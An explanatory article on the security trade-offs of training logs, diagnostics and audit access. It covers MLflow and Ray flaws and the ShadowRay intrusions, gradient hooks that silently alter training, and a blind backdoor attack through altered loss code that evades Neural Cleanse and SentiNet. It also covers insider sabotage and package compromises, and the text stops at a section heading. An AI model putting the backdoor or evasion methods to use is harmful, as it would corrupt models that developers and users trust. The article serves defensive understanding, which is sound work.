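# Security trade-offs of logging, diagnostics and audit access during machine learning training

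## What a training run records and who can see it

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters, the weights, in many small steps until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large run can last for months and go wrong without any outward sign, so developers keep a training record. This is everything they save about the run, including error measurements, copies of the weights, the order of the data, random seeds, settings and job logs. They also add diagnostics, which are pieces of code that take measurements during the run. Outside auditors may later ask for some of this material to check a company's claims about its model.

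Logging, diagnostics and audits all require access to the training process, whether to read from it, write to it or run code inside it. An attacker who gains the same access can steal data, falsify the record of the run or change the model. But a developer who records nothing cannot debug a failed run or prove much about a finished one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent checks on the companies that build the most capable models, calls this tension the transparency-security trade-off, in which openness makes accountability possible but can also expose information to people who would exploit it.

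### One training step

A run repeats one short procedure, often hundreds of thousands of times. The program draws a batch, a small group of examples, from the training data. The model produces an output for each example, and a loss function turns the gap between the outputs and the right answers into a single number, the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally an optimizer moves each weight a little way against its gradient. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, the update is

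$$g_t = \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t} \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),\,y\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss on one example $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48.

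The step takes about five lines of code. An example loop from Weights & Biases, a company that runs a service for tracking training runs, adds one line that sends the loss to the service every so many batches.

When the training program draws a batch, developers record the random seed, which is the number it uses to generate the shuffling, and sometimes the resulting order of examples. Without these, they cannot tell which examples the model saw just before the loss jumped. The loss takes the least storage and is usually the first thing anyone looks at. The full gradient is as large as the model, so developers tend to keep a summary of it. For example, the `watch` function from Weights & Biases logs histograms of the gradient values, by default every 1,000 batches. It uses hooks, which are functions that the training software calls at a set point, such as when a gradient is ready. The company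 recommends `watch` for diagnosing unstable training, gradients that shrink towards zero and "dead" neurons that have stopped responding.

After the update comes the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from which the run can restart after a crash. The weights alone are not enough for that. Most optimizers carry a memory from step to step; one common form, momentum, replaces $g_t$ in the update with a running sum

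$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t$$

where $\beta$, a number below 1, sets how quickly old gradients fade. A program that reloads $\theta_t$ but has lost $m_{t-1}$ will take a different next step from the one it would have taken. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, therefore tells developers to save the optimizer's state along with the weights, and suggests adding the latest loss and the epoch (the count of passes through the data).

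An audit requires more records than recovery does. To repeat a run and compare the result, an auditor needs the randomness used, all the training settings and the interval between checkpoints. The protocol in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also logs how the trainer's machine rounded its intermediate results, because small numerical differences between machines otherwise accumulate during training. Storage also limits how much can be kept for an audit. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, and a developer would have to keep the whole series until an inspector had examined it.

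### What developers log in practice

Ordinary machine learning code contains many logging statements. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a study of bad logging habits, starts from 86,143 logging statements in 444 open-source projects. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) examined 110 such projects and found that developers put most logging statements in model training and in the parts of the program unrelated to machine learning.

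Much of the output would be of little use to an auditor. For *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers classified 340 logging statements by hand. Of these, 14.1% recorded settings such as the learning rate, 5.0% recorded performance figures and 4.4% recorded model weights. Another 73.2% recorded no metric and were mostly debugging messages.

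The same study proposes what a record should contain to support an audit. Its list includes the performance figures and settings that developers already log, and adds measures of fairness between groups of people, measures of how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, the parameters of any formal privacy guarantee, and the encryption method used and how long encryption took. All 22 survey respondents agreed on the performance items, and agreement on the others ranged from about 82% to 95%. But the respondents were practitioners who build models, and the survey's response rate was 0.8%, so the list reflects what developers think an auditor would want. The list was also made with ethics and regulation in mind. Its encryption entries document how a project protected its data, not who opened or edited the logs.

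One respondent described trying to collect "as much information as possible about the entire training process", including gradients and model parameters. This is sensible for debugging, but it may put nearly everything a thief would want in a single data store.

### Reading, writing and running code

Three kinds of access matter for security. Someone with read access can look at or copy the metrics, checkpoints or data. Someone with write access can change the record, which alters what people believe about the model, or change the run's settings, data or weights, which alters the model itself. The third kind is the ability to run code inside the training process, which usually brings the other two with it because the code has the process's permissions. It can read the weights in memory, change a gradient or send a file elsewhere.

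A tool that looks like a display can also give its users control over a training run. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that adds controls to Aim, a dashboard for watching training runs. In its small example, a researcher is training BERT, a language model, on a classification task. She watches the validation loss, lowers the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, requests an evaluation and a checkpoint, and lets the run continue, all from the same workspace. Users can also request to pause or stop the run, or to load an earlier checkpoint. The dashboard uses the same service to show metrics and submit requests. For this to work, the developer adds a call to the tool's code in the training loop, where it runs at every step.

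The library runs code in the training process, anyone who can view the workspace can read the run, and anyone who can submit a request can write to the run. Requests can also come from a language model, as in the recorded runs, where GPT-5.5 sent them through the same queue.

Zhang and colleagues built several restraints into the system. The training code declares which settings may change, the system forces numerical values into a permitted range, and the loop applies requests only at points the developer has chosen. A journal records each request with its source, time and result. These measures considerably narrow what a remote user can do, which falls well short of running arbitrary code. They offer less protection against harmful requests that the rules allow, such as an order to stop the run. In one of the five demonstrations, the controller can also change how heavily the training draws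 on each source of data. Zhang and colleagues write that bounds, type checks and permissions cannot guarantee safe actions, and that high-stakes use needs approval gates and plans for rolling changes back.

### What an auditor can see

People who audit AI systems sort access differently, by how far into the model and the company it reaches. Brundage and colleagues use four levels:

| Level | What the auditor can reach |
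|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the system and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see part of its workings, such as its written-out reasoning, the probabilities behind its word choices or some internal activations |
| White-box | Also see all activations, the weights and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data and training details, source code, documentation, logs, internal company documents, versions of the model that do not refuse requests, and the ability to fine-tune the model |

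The first three kinds of access are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have it without access to the weights. The same paper's glossary instead counts training data as part of white-box access. The table's division suits a discussion of training better, because a company can show its data while withholding its weights, or the reverse, and each disclosure exposes it to different losses.

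The logs, settings and data order in a training record are outside-the-box material, but every checkpoint contains weights. A company that handed over its complete record would therefore also be giving white-box access to every saved stage of the model. In practice, evaluators rarely get more than black-box access.

### Four adversaries

A malicious insider already has a legitimate account, whereas an outside intruder must first break in, say with a stolen password or through a dashboard left open to the internet. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) compares machine learning with the classical principles of computer security, one of which is that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows the design. Papernot argues against relying on secrecy because an employee can leak a model that outsiders could previously only query, turning a black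 box into a white box.

The developer can be the adversary too. A company might train on data it had promised to leave out, then deceive regulators, customers and others with a training record that omits that data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) formalizes this problem. A "Prover" gives a "Verifier" a transcript containing the dataset, the training details and the series of checkpoints. The Verifier needs tests that the Prover will pass, with high probability, if and only if the reported dataset is the one actually used. Ordinary auditing offers limited assurance here, since Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

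An auditor may leak what the company has shown them, or alter it if the audit account has write access.

The same defence can work against several parties because it targets an action, whoever performs it. Suppose the training software computes a hash of each log entry (a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes) and immediately sends it to an outside party. Checking the log against these hashes would reveal later changes by the developer, an intruder who edits the log, an insider who deletes a line or an auditor who doctors a copy. It would not reveal an entry that was false when the developer wrote it, and the hashes would not stop anyone from reading the log.

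Showing an auditor more of a training run makes it easier to catch a developer who lies about it, but also gives the auditor more to leak. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats this conflict as a design constraint. The developer at first supplies only hashes of the training transcript, and the auditor must be able to check that the transcript is correct without ever seeing the raw data.

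Papernot expected adversaries to target whatever a developer collects to support auditing, so he wrote that the logs must be tamperproof. He regarded this as a traditional problem of data integrity, not one specific to machine learning. He is surely right about the stored file, and the methods for protecting it come largely from general computer security. Interpreting an intact log is harder. Papernot called it particularly difficult to record compromises in machine learning, because researchers understand poorly how a model's training shapes its behaviour on new inputs. An administrator who finds a changed line in a password file knows what has happened, but someone who finds an odd batch in an intact training log may not know whether it affected the model.

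### Poisoning and backdoors

Odd batches matter because of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if a spam filter learns from messages its users have labelled, a spammer can open many accounts and mark his own advertisements as legitimate, which teaches the filter to let them through. He can do this without access to the company's computers.

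A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a road sign classifier might identify stop signs correctly in every test but label them as speed limits when they have a small yellow square stuck to them. An attacker could create this backdoor in several ways, one of which is to add pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limits, to the training data. Developers use the same technique to watermark their own models with a secret response, which lets them recognise a stolen copy by querying it.

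Papernot sketched a defence that uses a diagnostic to decide which updates a model accepts. For a model that keeps learning from incoming data, the developer computes a candidate update for each batch, compares it with the current model on held-out examples, and discards both the update and the batch if performance shifts too much. The attacker then has to introduce changes gradually, which makes the attack harder. But anyone who can alter the held-out examples or the threshold can influence what the model learns. A backdoor would also tend to pass the check, because the model would behave normally on held-out examples that lack the trigger.

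## Tracking servers and dashboards as a way into the training cluster

Teams that train models usually send the training record to a tracking server, which receives, stores and displays the metrics and files of training runs. Large runs also need a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. The software that manages the cluster usually has a dashboard that shows which machines are busy and what each job has printed. The tracking server and the dashboard are both web applications, so anyone who can reach them over the network can try to use them.

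Attackers have entered training clusters through two popular open-source tools, MLflow and Ray. MLflow includes a tracking server. Ray runs Python programs across many machines, and its dashboard displays jobs and accepts new ones.

### What these services can reach

When a training program logs its loss, the MLflow server writes the number to a database. Larger files, such as checkpoints, go into file storage, often rented from a cloud provider. According to MLflow's documentation, the server by default holds the credentials for that storage and relays the files, so its users can reach every file that the server can. An attacker who breaks into the server can therefore reach all the stored files too. Developers can instead give each training program its own credentials and let it write to the storage directly. The maintainers warn that this may be worse for security governance, and it does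 put copies of the credentials in more places.

A server on a rented cloud machine can also obtain credentials that nobody entered. The cloud provider's metadata service, which only programs on the machine can reach, issues temporary credentials for whatever the owner has allowed the machine to do. Ray clusters tend to hold even more secrets, because jobs often take database passwords and keys for outside services from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. An intruder on the machine can read those too.

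By default, MLflow's server starts with a single command, requires no password and accepts connections only from the same machine, which is reasonable on a laptop. To share results with colleagues or run the server in a container, the developer changes a setting to allow connections from other machines. Turning on the login is a separate task that, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, requires installing extra packages, setting a secret key and starting the server with another option. It is easy to open the server to colleagues and forget to turn on the login. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* acknowledges this gap, stating that the default settings are safe for local development and that production use needs explicit configuration.

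### The MLflow webhook flaw

A webhook is a web address that a server contacts when a chosen event occurs. For example, a team might set up MLflow to notify the team's chat service whenever someone registers a new model. MLflow also has a test function that sends a trial message to the address and shows the user the reply.

Before MLflow 3.15.0, a stranger could use the webhook test function to read data inside the server's private network. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-64849 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws). On a server without a login, the function required no credentials. MLflow checked that the webhook's address was public, but according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, it checked only the address the user supplied. If the machine at that address replied with a redirect, the server followed it without checking the new destination. The server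 also looked up the address again when it connected, and the answer could have changed since the check. The server then returned the reply to the caller.

This attack is a server-side request forgery. An outsider cannot contact the cloud metadata service, but the MLflow server can, so the outsider gets the server to fetch the temporary credentials and receives them as the reply to a test message.

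The maintainers had already fixed this feature once. Earlier versions did not check the webhook's address at all, a flaw recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026). Version 3.10.0 added the check that attackers later bypassed. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, the server in version 3.15.0 instead checks the network address at the other end as soon as a connection opens, before it sends anything. A redirect opens a new connection, so it goes through the same check.

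SecureLayer7, a security company, dates the first two reports of the flaw to 12 and 26 June 2026. The public CVE record followed on 17 August and named version 3.15.0 as the fix. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the "CVE assignment", which presumably means the record's publication, since GitHub had reserved the number on 20 July. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited flaws. An organisation that waited for the public record before updating may have had only hours before attacks began.

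Early reports named every version before 3.15.0 as vulnerable. A later wording of the record, reproduced in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), narrows this to versions from 3.3.0 onwards and adds that the flaw does not bypass MLflow's login. On a server with the login switched on, only someone with a valid account could have exploited the flaw.

The record rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. The low integrity rating can mislead anyone worried about tampering, because stolen cloud credentials let an attacker do whatever their permissions allow. A tracking server that stores checkpoints needs permission to write to the storage. If the stolen credentials carry that permission, the attacker can overwrite checkpoints as well as copy them.

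*MLflow Tracking Server*, an entry in the catalogue of the security company Pentest-Tools, covers CVE-2025-11201, a flaw that gave attackers more direct control and became public on 29 October 2025. The server did not properly confine the file path that a user gives as the source of a model. Someone without an account could point the path outside the intended folder and then run code on the server. The entry does not mark the flaw as being on CISA's list. MLflow can reject model sources that don't match an approved pattern, but only if the operator writes one.

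### Ray's open job interface

Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard can submit any program as a job, and Ray runs it on the cluster without requiring a login. This vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8.

Security researchers reported this flaw in Ray along with four others in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four but disputed this one, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code. According to Ray's documentation, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", for example with firewalls and private networks. Anyscale agreed that Ray should eventually have an authorization feature, but postponed it because the work was complex and might break existing programs. Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, recounted these events in March 2024 and argued that the dispute had left users exposed.

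Anyscale's position makes sense for a cluster on a closed network, used only by people who may run code on it anyway, because such a cluster loses little by having no password. But Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, encouraged operators to open the dashboard on all network interfaces. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not known that the dashboard accepted jobs. Many scanning tools also ignored the flaw because it was labeled "disputed", so security teams that relied on those tools got no warning.

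Even on a closed network, an attacker can get in through a developer's browser. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page submit jobs to Ray when a developer visited the page. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking whether the User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. The programmer who wrote this check called it "very weak" in a code comment. According to GCVE's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), a copy of Ray's security advisory, Firefox and Safari let a page change that header. Chrome was unaffected only because a bug prevented the change.

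The attack also needs DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to the machine running Ray. The browser treats both as the same website, so it lets the attacker's page talk to Ray. That machine can be the developer's computer or part of a Ray cluster elsewhere on the company's private network, because the browser is already behind the firewall.

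Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw and added token-based login, which is off by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attack requires a developer to visit the page and the rebinding to work. CISA's assessment of 28 November 2025, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), listed a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

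Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to attacks through Ray's job interface. In 2024, it reported a campaign that had compromised hundreds of clusters, including some at medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. The oldest trace was a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker remote control of a machine, from 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. Most of the clusters Oligo identified were running reverse shells or cryptocurrency miners. The graphics processors (GPUs) that people rent for training can also mine cryptocurrency, so the attackers could earn money from a cluster whatever was stored on it.

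In Oligo's report *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed a second campaign to different attackers. These attackers submitted a job that listed every machine in the cluster and started their program on each one. Because they used Ray's ordinary scheduling, they needed no further flaw to spread. The compromised clusters then searched the internet for other open dashboards. The attackers distributed their programs from the code-hosting site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November 2025. They moved to GitHub, which blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours.

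Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some later summaries wrongly give this as the number of compromised servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or compromised, without giving its size, and some of the machines were honeypots, decoys meant to attract attackers. The growth in real exposed clusters is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the additional servers were honeypots.

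The job logs appear to have helped the attackers. Ray stores each job's output, including error messages, and displays it on the dashboard. Lumelsky and Elbaz found jobs in which the attackers' programs had failed with permission errors, followed by adapted versions that succeeded. They concluded that the attackers had read the detailed error messages and corrected their programs. They inferred this from the sequence of jobs, but the inference is reasonable because developers use the same messages this way.

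Oligo's researchers also depended on those logs. They used the job history to find the theft of password files in the first campaign and many of the reverse shells in both. If Ray had recorded less, the attackers would have had a harder time debugging, but the investigators would have lost much of their evidence. Restricting who can read the logs makes debugging harder for attackers and preserves the evidence for investigators.

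The dashboard was less helpful for spotting the mining. On one cluster with Nvidia A100 processors, it showed 0% GPU use even though 23.9 GB of GPU memory was full. Lumelsky and Elbaz traced these readings to a miner that the attackers had started as a subprocess, a program launched by another program, whose work was missing from Ray's figure. A model sitting idle in memory could have produced the same readings. The attackers also hid in other ways, such as renaming their programs to look like parts of the operating system. They claimed only about 60% of a cluster's resources to leave enough for the owner's jobs.

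An operator who checked the dashboard would have seen spare capacity. That reading came from the cluster's own software, and the intruder could run code alongside it. The intruder would probably find it harder to distort figures from outside the cluster, such as electricity use or the cloud provider's monitoring.

### Theft and tampering

Good evidence shows that attackers stole credentials by these routes. In 2024, the job history on several machines showed that they had copied files of password hashes. In the second campaign, they took a MySQL login from job settings and configuration files, which gave them full control of a live application's database. watchTowr reported that attackers stole cloud credentials and other secrets in the MLflow attacks.

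Oligo's longer lists include items that attackers could reach but are not known to have taken or used. In 2024 it found keys to other machines and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe on compromised servers, but it did not show that attackers had used each of them. One server in the second campaign also had access to a network drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz rightly note that attackers could steal such models, but do not document a case in which they did.

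An attacker could also have changed a model, since someone who can run code on the training machines can edit the training data, swap a checkpoint or rewrite the metrics. Some of the exposed tokens belonged to accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and let the holder overwrite models there. A substituted checkpoint file can also contain code that runs when someone loads it.

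There appears to be no public case of an attacker poisoning a model through an exposed tracking server or Ray dashboard. Oligo wrote in 2024 that attackers could "infect models during the training phase", but described no instance of it. One likely reason is that people who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked hardware want to go unnoticed and have nothing to gain from a backdoor in the owner's model.

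The lack of known cases is still weak evidence that none has occurred. Oligo's researchers detected intrusions by finding miners, reverse shells and suspicious jobs, none of which would reveal a few altered training examples. An attacker poisoning a model could also avoid the heavy processor use that tends to expose miners.

### Defences

A login would have stopped strangers from using either MLflow's webhook test or Ray's job interface, and it takes little effort to set up. But MLflow's built-in login creates an administrator account whose default password appears in the public documentation, and it doesn't limit login attempts. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2652*, versions up to 3.9.0 left some functions open in one server configuration even with the login switched on. Strangers could submit and cancel jobs, read the results, and insert false traces (step-by-step records of what an AI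 application did). Version 3.10.0 fixed this.

For production use, MLflow's maintainers recommend a reverse proxy or a virtual private network (VPN). A reverse proxy is a separate server that receives every request first and can check who sent it. It protects all the functions behind it, including any that the programmers forgot to protect with a check. Lumelsky and Elbaz also advise putting a proxy with authorization in front of Ray's dashboard if people need network access to it.

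By default, every user who logs in to MLflow can read every experiment on the server. A company that creates an account for an outside auditor should change that default and then grant access only to the relevant experiment. Otherwise the auditor, or anyone who steals the auditor's password, can read every other team's runs.

Network isolation keeps a service away from people who scan the internet for open dashboards, which is how the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns found their victims. Operators can isolate a dashboard by setting firewall rules and having it listen only on an internal address. Anyscale provides a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside. The browser attack on Ray is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone. Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has offered some protection against that kind of attack by refusing requests for hostnames that are not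 on an approved list.

Restricting outgoing connections is useful but harder. The ShadowRay attackers downloaded their programs from GitLab and GitHub, which many training jobs also need, and their miners sent encrypted traffic that looked like ordinary web browsing. Blocking an MLflow server from the cloud metadata service would have prevented the credential theft of August 2026, but a server that gets its own storage credentials from that service would stop working.

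If an attacker gets in, the damage depends on what the credentials allow. Credentials from a metadata service are already short-lived, but this helps little while the flaw remains open, because the attacker can request new ones. Narrow permissions limit the damage more. A tracking server needs access only to its own file store, and a training job rarely needs the password to a live customer database. In MLflow 3.15.0, the web interface can download files stored directly in Amazon's storage service through presigned links, which are both narrow and short-lived because each link opens one file for a limited time.

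A training job has to send metrics but usually has no reason to read other runs, so its account could be allowed only to add entries, an arrangement called send-only logging. An attacker who stole the account's password from a compromised machine could not use it to browse the training record.

MLflow has no permission that only allows sending logs. An account needs the "edit" level to log a metric, and that level also lets it read the experiment and update its runs. A team that wants send-only logging would have to put a small relay between the jobs and the server and set the relay to accept only new entries. The relay would still pass on false metrics from a job that an attacker controls, and it would not stop someone with access to the server from rewriting entries already stored there.

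## Hooks, callbacks and checkpoint files that run code during training

Many diagnostics run inside the training program, so an attacker who controls their code can tamper with a run without needing access to a dashboard. Harmful code can also arrive in an installed package or in a file that looks like plain data.

### Hooks that change what they measure

After PyTorch computes a gradient, it passes the gradient to any hook the developer has attached. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_hook*, the hook can return a new gradient, which PyTorch then uses instead of the original. The hook in the documentation's example doubles the gradient. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_hook* describes a function that attaches one hook to every layer of a model and is intended only for debugging and profiling, but this hook can also replace gradients. A forward hook,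 which runs after a layer computes its output, can replace that output before the next layer receives it.

Some developers use hooks to shrink very large gradients and keep training stable, and researchers use them to alter a layer's output and see how the rest of the model responds. But developers attach these hooks in the same way as hooks that only measure, so a reviewer has to read a hook's code to know whether it changes the result.

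Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient descent should lower the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. A developer has attached a hook that zeroes small values to tidy a histogram, but the hook mistakenly returns the edited copy, (2, 0), in place of the gradient. The first weight still falls by 0.2, but the second doesn't move. If the hook does this at every step, the second weight never changes during the run.

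The loss may fall anyway. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta \; g \cdot \hat{g}$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat{g}$ is the one the optimizer receives. Without the fault, this gives −0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −0.5. With the fault, it gives −0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 0) = −0.4. Someone watching the loss curve would see a run that was learning a little slowly, which has many innocent explanations. The gradient log might not help either, because a logging hook that ran before the faulty one would have recorded the correct (2, 1). Logging how far each weight actually moved would reveal the problem.

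A callback is a similar function that the training software calls at larger events, such as the end of an epoch or the saving of a checkpoint. Training frameworks typically pass it the model and the optimizer, so a callback written to record progress can also change the weights, the learning rate or the files the run saves.

### Backdoors from the loss code

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by changing only the code that computes the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) assumed an attacker who slips altered loss code into a library that other people use for training. The attacker knows the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data, but can't change the optimizer. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the actual data, the running code or the finished model.

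For each batch, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the labels the attacker wants and computes a second loss on these copies. It returns a mixture of the two:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\, \ell_{m} + \alpha_1\, \ell_{m^*}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the real task, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the backdoor task, and the coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The rest of the training program runs as usual and trains the model on both tasks.

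The coefficients are difficult to choose. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its intended task and someone notices. An attacker who could watch the run would adjust the coefficients by trial and error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code instead sets them during training, using an existing method for training one model on conflicting goals. It computes the gradient of each loss and chooses the mixture that makes the combined gradient as short as possible.

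The attack barely affected accuracy on ordinary inputs:

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy on the real task, without and with the attack | Accuracy on the backdoor task, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
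| Judge film reviews | A director's name | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

In the face-counting experiment, the trigger made the model identify four chosen people instead of counting faces. In the film experiment, the model rated reviews as positive if they mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. An attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the reviews, because any reviewer who mentioned him would set off the backdoor.

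The code creates the poisoned examples in memory, so the dataset on disk stays clean. A company could therefore keep a complete and truthful record of its data, data order and random seeds and still train a backdoored model. The record would also need to include the exact code.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack against three defences and evaded all of them. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes a model give the same wrong label to any image. It easily found the backdoor when the attack included nothing to hide it. But the attackers could add a third loss that trained the model to resist such patches. The backdoored model then looked cleaner than a normal one, and its accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that the model relies on too heavily. A different extra loss hid that region and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

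The third defence, gradient shaping, limits how far unusual examples can influence the model and adds random noise. It worked against ordinary poisoning of 1% of the dataset but failed against the blind attack, which altered the loss in every batch, so the backdoor examples were no longer unusual.

They regarded two other defences as more promising. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a small change to an input won't change the model's answer. It rules out backdoors with tiny triggers, such as a single pixel, but not those set off by a name or a physical object. Their own proposal is to check the computational graph, the list of operations that leads from the input to the loss. An expert verifies and signs the correct graph, and the training program compares the actual graph with it at every step. The attack's second loss needs an extra pass through the model, which would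 add operations to the graph.

They built a prototype of this check but did not report how often it catches attacks. The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. A hook attached to a gradient can change the training without adding any operation to the graph, so hooks would need a separate check.

These experiments are old and used small models (the language model had 82 million weights), so the accuracy figures may not apply to the largest current models. Later theory supports the pessimism about testing finished models. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For one simple type of model, they showed that a backdoor could stay hidden even from someone who had the weights and the training data. The trainer in that proof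 tampered only with the random numbers used in training.

### The ByteDance intern

A member of the team may already have permission to change the training code. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said his actions had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models.

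ByteDance then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleges that he deliberately sabotaged his team's training jobs by altering code, according to a November 2024 Reuters report that relied on Chinese state media.

Some posts went much further, claiming that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, figures that ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. Anonymous posts also alleged that the intern had hidden harmful code in shared model files. They further alleged that he had attended the meetings where colleagues investigated their failing runs, and had used what he learned to adjust his attacks. ByteDance's statement confirmed neither allegation.

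The allegation about the meetings is unproven, but the method is quite plausible. If the team agrees to rerun a failed job on Monday with gradient logging on, a saboteur at the meeting would know to leave that job alone. A team that suspects sabotage could plan such checks in a smaller group, but would then have fewer people to help find what may well be an ordinary bug.

### Compromised packages

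Most of the code in a training program comes from outside the team. The PyTorch Lightning framework, for example, runs the training loop and calls the developer's callbacks. On 30 April 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of its `lightning` package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install software from. This is the best documented attack of 2026 on a package made for training.

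The malicious code started as soon as a program imported the package. According to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, a report from the security company Safety, it ran in the background with its output hidden and could collect credentials for GitHub and the main cloud providers. The package had more than 11 million downloads a month. PyPI blocked the two versions within hours. In an advisory reproduced in GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed either version to replace every exposed credential and rebuild the affected machines.

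The attacker seems to have bypassed the project's normal release process. Lightning's maintainers usually publish three related packages within seconds of each other, but only one received the new versions. Costa also found that the malicious files came from a machine with a different version of Python, and that the project's GitHub page had no matching releases. The security company Snyk concluded that the attacker had probably uploaded the files directly with a stolen long-lived token. Snyk noted that users had been waiting weeks for version 2.6.2, so it wouldn't have looked strange when it appeared. The maintainers' advisory, last updated on 12 May, did not give a definite cause.

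When an outside researcher reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, an account associated with the project closed the report within about a minute. Costa considers this consistent with a hijacked account.

None of these accounts reports that the code changed anyone's model. The attacker apparently wanted credentials, but code that runs on import could also have attached a hook or replaced the loss function.

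Another attack, in October 2026, appears to have started with logs. The target was LiteLLM, which is not training software but a tool that passes requests from applications to language models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the company believes an intruder entered its internal deployment and found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs. The intruder used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release, and a third to delete workflow records, which left investigators with less evidence. The company had seen a coding assistant put such tokens into its responses, so a log of full responses could contain them. A team that logs everything its training jobs print runs the same risk.

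Attackers may also disguise their code as a diagnostic. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, a malicious version of Microsoft's package for building AI agents included a file called `af_runtime_diag.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used the package.

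### Checkpoints, settings and datasets that contain code

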